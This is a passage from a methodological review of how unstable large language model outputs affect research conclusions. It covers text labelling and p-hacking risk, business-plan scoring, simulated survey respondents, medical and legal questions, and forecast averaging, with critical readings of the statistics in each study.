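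There is little evidence about how one person's labels change over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months, and three models did it ten times each. The expert's labels scored 0.17 to 0.29 for consistency across attempts and the models' scored 0.50 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' runs were almost simultaneous, which partly explains their higher scores.

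In two of the myths, the expert also tended to begin the same function one step earlier or later than before, while the models more often began it in the same place. This may be a personal habit, since there was only one expert, who had also designed the labels, but a correlation between two entropies would not show this kind of difference.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that separates several sources of variation in labels, including item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise. A model could find the same texts difficult as people do without sharing the other sources of variation. To test this, researchers would need many people to label the same texts twice. They could then check whether a model's instability predicts which texts an individual will label differently the second time, after accounting for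 how much people disagree with one another about each text.

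## Applied studies: what the instability does to conclusions and decisions

Unstable answers do the most harm when someone publishes a finding or makes a decision based on them. In Chen and colleagues' survey experiment, for example, the answers from simulated users would often have led a hypothetical team to choose the wrong target group. Applied studies follow a model's answers through to a conclusion and count how often that conclusion changes. They can rarely identify the cause, because switching models changes many things at once and companies seldom disclose how their servers handle a request.

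### When labels become findings

A political scientist might want to know whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researcher can have a model label thousands of sentences, instead of paying people to do it, and then test whether the difference between the parties is statistically significant. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined 2,361 hypotheses of this kind, using 37 labelling tasks from earlier social science research. They had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

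GPT-4o, the best of the 18, found a significant difference in 26.3 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7 per cent of the time and reversed it 4.3 per cent of the time. The study's headline figure of 31 per cent is the average of the error rates for the two kinds of case:

$$\frac{26.3 + (31.7 + 4.3)}{2} \approx 31.$$

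The error rate is not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. For the smallest models it was about 50 per cent, hardly better than the 53 per cent from random labels.

Random labels produced false positives 8 per cent of the time, far less often than GPT-4o's labels did. Random errors tend to hide differences between groups, but errors that depend on the group can create them. Suppose each party's manifesto has 1,000 sentences, 400 of them right-wing, and a model labels 95 per cent of the sentences correctly. If all 50 errors in the Conservative manifesto turn left-wing sentences into right-wing ones, and all 50 in the Labour manifesto do the opposite, the model will count 450 right-wing sentences in the Conservative manifesto and 350 in the Labour one. This difference is highly significant even though the true counts are equal, and it would become more significant if the manifestos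 were longer and the error rates stayed the same.

Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive, even though the results are almost the same. False positives were most common near the 0.05 threshold, at close to 70 per cent, but errors were still frequent far from it.

Baumann and colleagues also treat human labels as the truth, an assumption that Nakamura and colleagues challenge because careful annotators often disagree. When several annotators had labelled a text and disagreed, Baumann and colleagues removed it. This makes the assumption safer but leaves out the most ambiguous texts. The removals also weaken their finding that the risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to how well the annotators agreed. Afterwards, most of the tasks with a known agreement score had perfect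 agreement, so there was little variation to test.

### Choosing the answer in advance

The study's other well-known figure is that for 68.3 per cent of the differences in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference in the opposite direction. A researcher had 90 or more combinations to try for each hypothesis, so this is the share of differences that someone determined to cheat could reverse. The average combination reversed about 8 per cent. An honest researcher who picked one combination at random would get the direction wrong 4 to 16 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

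Restricting the choice to the seven best models makes cheating harder, but not hard enough. With that restriction, someone could still make 69.7 per cent of non-existent effects statistically significant, down from 94.4 per cent.

In an analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, prompt design accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variance. The analysis explained only 15 per cent of the total variance. It also compared only broad types of prompt, such as those with and without worked examples, so it does not measure the effect of paraphrasing.

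The estimated size of an effect can depend on which model labelled the data, even when the direction is the same for every model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an education experiment using eight models to score the students' science essays. The estimated benefit of the teaching programme ranged from 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B.

Collecting human labels was the most effective remedy that Baumann and colleagues tested. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10 per cent. Using 1,000 labels reduced the overall error rate to about 20 per cent, lower than for any model. A small human sample is imprecise, but its errors are less likely to favour one group. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also controlled false positives, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

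*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they cannot have tried in advance. In the paper's preregistered test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the older model did not produce one on the new model. Baumann and colleagues studied only models from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates may be different for current models.

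### One pair of business plans

Management researchers use models to score business plans and investor pitches. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how stable such scores are by repeatedly asking which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. They kept the two descriptions the same and asked the question in five wordings meant to be equivalent, 20 times each.

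Rearranging the clauses moved the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other four wordings. Replacing words with synonyms moved it by 3 points from the original, which was not statistically significant. Some changes to the meaning had larger effects. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the founder moved the result by 85 points.

The 8 to 28 points can be judged against the variation between runs of an identical prompt. In 100 such runs, GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business ranged from 68 to 92 per cent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points. If runs are independent, the difference between two averages of 20 runs would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the effect of rearranging the clauses is real. But with only one pair of descriptions, we can't tell whether that wording would shift every comparison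 in the same direction or raise some and lower others, in which case much of the effect would cancel out in an average over many businesses.

Camuffo and colleagues report that the 24-point range persists at temperature zero and attribute this to hardware and rounding. That explanation is doubtful, because moving a probability from 68 to 92 per cent requires the gap between two token scores to change by about 1.7, and the gap changed by about 0.13 in Yuan and colleagues' example of rounding. The company's servers may have differed in some other way, but an outside researcher can't check this.

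The six models in the study also disagreed with one another. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first business every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the choice of model determined the outcome in 90 per cent of annotations. Six models answering at random with the reported frequencies would fail to be unanimous about 93 per cent of the time, so the 90 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds.

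Their protocol for more reliable labels has several steps:

- Define the concept, with a concrete example for every point on the scale.
- Write three to five equivalent prompts and randomise the order of the options.
- Run each prompt 20 times on two unrelated models, then combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance.
- Send texts to people when agreement between prompts or models is low.
- Have experts label 5 to 10 per cent of the texts if the labels will go into a regression, and use those labels to correct the estimates.

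For an either-or label, this means 120 to 200 model calls per text, or at least 1.2 million for 10,000 texts. Messing's results suggest that most of the 20 repeats would add little precision. The protocol also advises against using models for decisions such as hiring and diagnosis, and for concepts on which disagreement among experts is more than noise.

### 252 ways to simulate the same people

Researchers who simulate survey respondents have even more choices to make. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used data from 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one measuring belief that the world is just and the other measuring gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated each person in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or reasoning settings, three amounts of personal information and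 three ways of presenting the questions.

The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. Small changes could shift it considerably. Under one set of choices, GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.00 at temperature 0.5, 0.24 at temperature 1 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

Chance accounts for part of this, because a correlation based on 85 people is imprecise. If the true correlation had been 0.26 in every simulation, the 232 usable results would still have ranged from roughly −0.05 to 0.5. The actual range was about twice as wide, so the choices also mattered. However, each simulation ran only once, so the study can't separate the effect of a setting from variation between runs.

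Cummins also compared the simulations with a human benchmark by repeatedly splitting the 85 people into two halves. The correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations were typically off by 0.26. For this question, a typical simulation was nearly as informative as about 42 more people. But the simulation that most often beat the human benchmark received no personal information, so it can't have succeeded by simulating those people.

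Cummins tested whether the same problem affects published results by repeating part of Argyle and colleagues' 2023 study with 500 of the original survey's respondents. In the original simulation, the relationships between survey answers had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the real survey. Across 53 usable alternative configurations, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The highest came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full background information, a combination that had done worse than most in the first experiment.

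Picking whichever settings best match some human data can therefore be misleading. When Cummins chose the best simulation using half of the 85 people, its correlation was within 0.003 of theirs, but it was off by 0.38 on the other half. With the larger political survey, the match declined only from 0.88 to 0.80. Cummins recommends choosing settings on one part of the human data, testing them on the rest, and publishing the results for all reasonable settings. Since this requires human data anyway, Cummins also asks why a researcher would not simply collect more.

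### Medical and legal questions

The evidence from medicine is weaker than the wording of the studies suggests. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models on exam questions from the MedMCQA collection, with 100 per condition. In one example, restructuring the description of a patient changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs.

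| Valid responses | Original questions | Medical synonyms | Restructured sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% |

These falls of up to 6 points hardly support the paper's conclusion that such unpredictability is "unacceptable", and they may not reflect medical errors. Alkaeed defines the measure as the share of valid responses but elsewhere treats it as accuracy. BioBERT was built to analyse text rather than write replies, yet it scored nearly the same as GPT-3.5, which suggests that the measure is a poor test of medical knowledge. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The study also did not repeat the original questions,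 so it has no measure of how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

The legal evidence is much better. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US appeals court cases on which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments and changed the names. The researchers then asked three other models 20 times, at temperature zero, which side should win.

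| | Questions with at least one different answer in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable if even one answer differs from the rest, and GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many of their unstable questions. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of giving its less common answer, that answer has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. Still, a lawyer who asks only once cannot tell whether the reply is the usual one. The study reports that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the court significantly more often than chance, but this treats 10,000 replies to 500 questions as independent. Allowing for the repeats gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so none of the three models was clearly better or worse than a coin toss.

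A legal expert who compared conflicting replies from the same model found no unsound analysis. The replies had simply weighed the arguments differently. This resembles the ambivalent respondent in Zaller and Feldman's theory, who answers according to whichever considerations come to mind. But the models did not waver on the same cases. The correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability was particular to each model and not a sign that a case was especially hard. (Because judges had split on every case, the data can't show whether models waver less on easy ones.)

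Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest several possible causes, including the order of arithmetic and differences between servers, but could not test them on commercial systems. They also tried o1, which always runs at temperature 1, and found it unstable on 14 of 50 questions. All of these models are now several generations old. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a later study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal terms, notes that picking a winner requires weighing every issue in a case. The instability might therefore differ on narrower legal questions.

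### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Asking 20 times and taking the majority answer would make these legal verdicts more repeatable, but not much closer to the courts' decisions. The reason can be seen in more detail in forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against events. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the usual approach in forecasting tournaments is to let a model search for information and then combine several of its forecasts.

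*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) measured the gain from averaging ten forecasts by GPT-5.1. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Averaging improved the score by 7 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.142. Consistency improved much more. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and averaging cut the squared error in that sum by 76 per cent.

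If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90 per cent of the variance between runs. The improvements therefore imply that noise between runs caused about 85 per cent of the inconsistency but only 7 per cent of the Brier score. Averaging a thousand runs would lower the score only to about 0.141. The remaining error comes from mistakes the model makes on every run and from events nobody could have predicted.

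Combining different models can help more, but only if they make different mistakes. If $n$ forecasters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as more forecasters are added, but the first does not. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

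| Error variance left after averaging | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.2, typical of people | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.77, the three models | 85% | 79% | 77% |

On these figures, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This may understate the models' independence, because unpredictable events also make errors look alike. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, their forecasts miss by the same amount on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake.

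Other results suggest that combining models helps little when their forecasts are similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, so combining them helped only slightly. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 models predicted how well new ventures would do. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and averaging them with the other 19 models' weaker predictions was less accurate. But *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as that of a human crowd.

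A proposal called opinion fuzzing would apply this approach to any question of judgement. The user asks several models the same question in many wordings and from several simulated points of view, then examines both the average answer and how the answers differ. If one wording consistently raises the estimate, the user can discount that wording. The simulated viewpoints are the least reliable part, since models tend to exaggerate differences between groups. If every model makes the same mistake in every wording, the answers will be wrong but agree closely, and only human labels or the eventual outcome can reveal the error.
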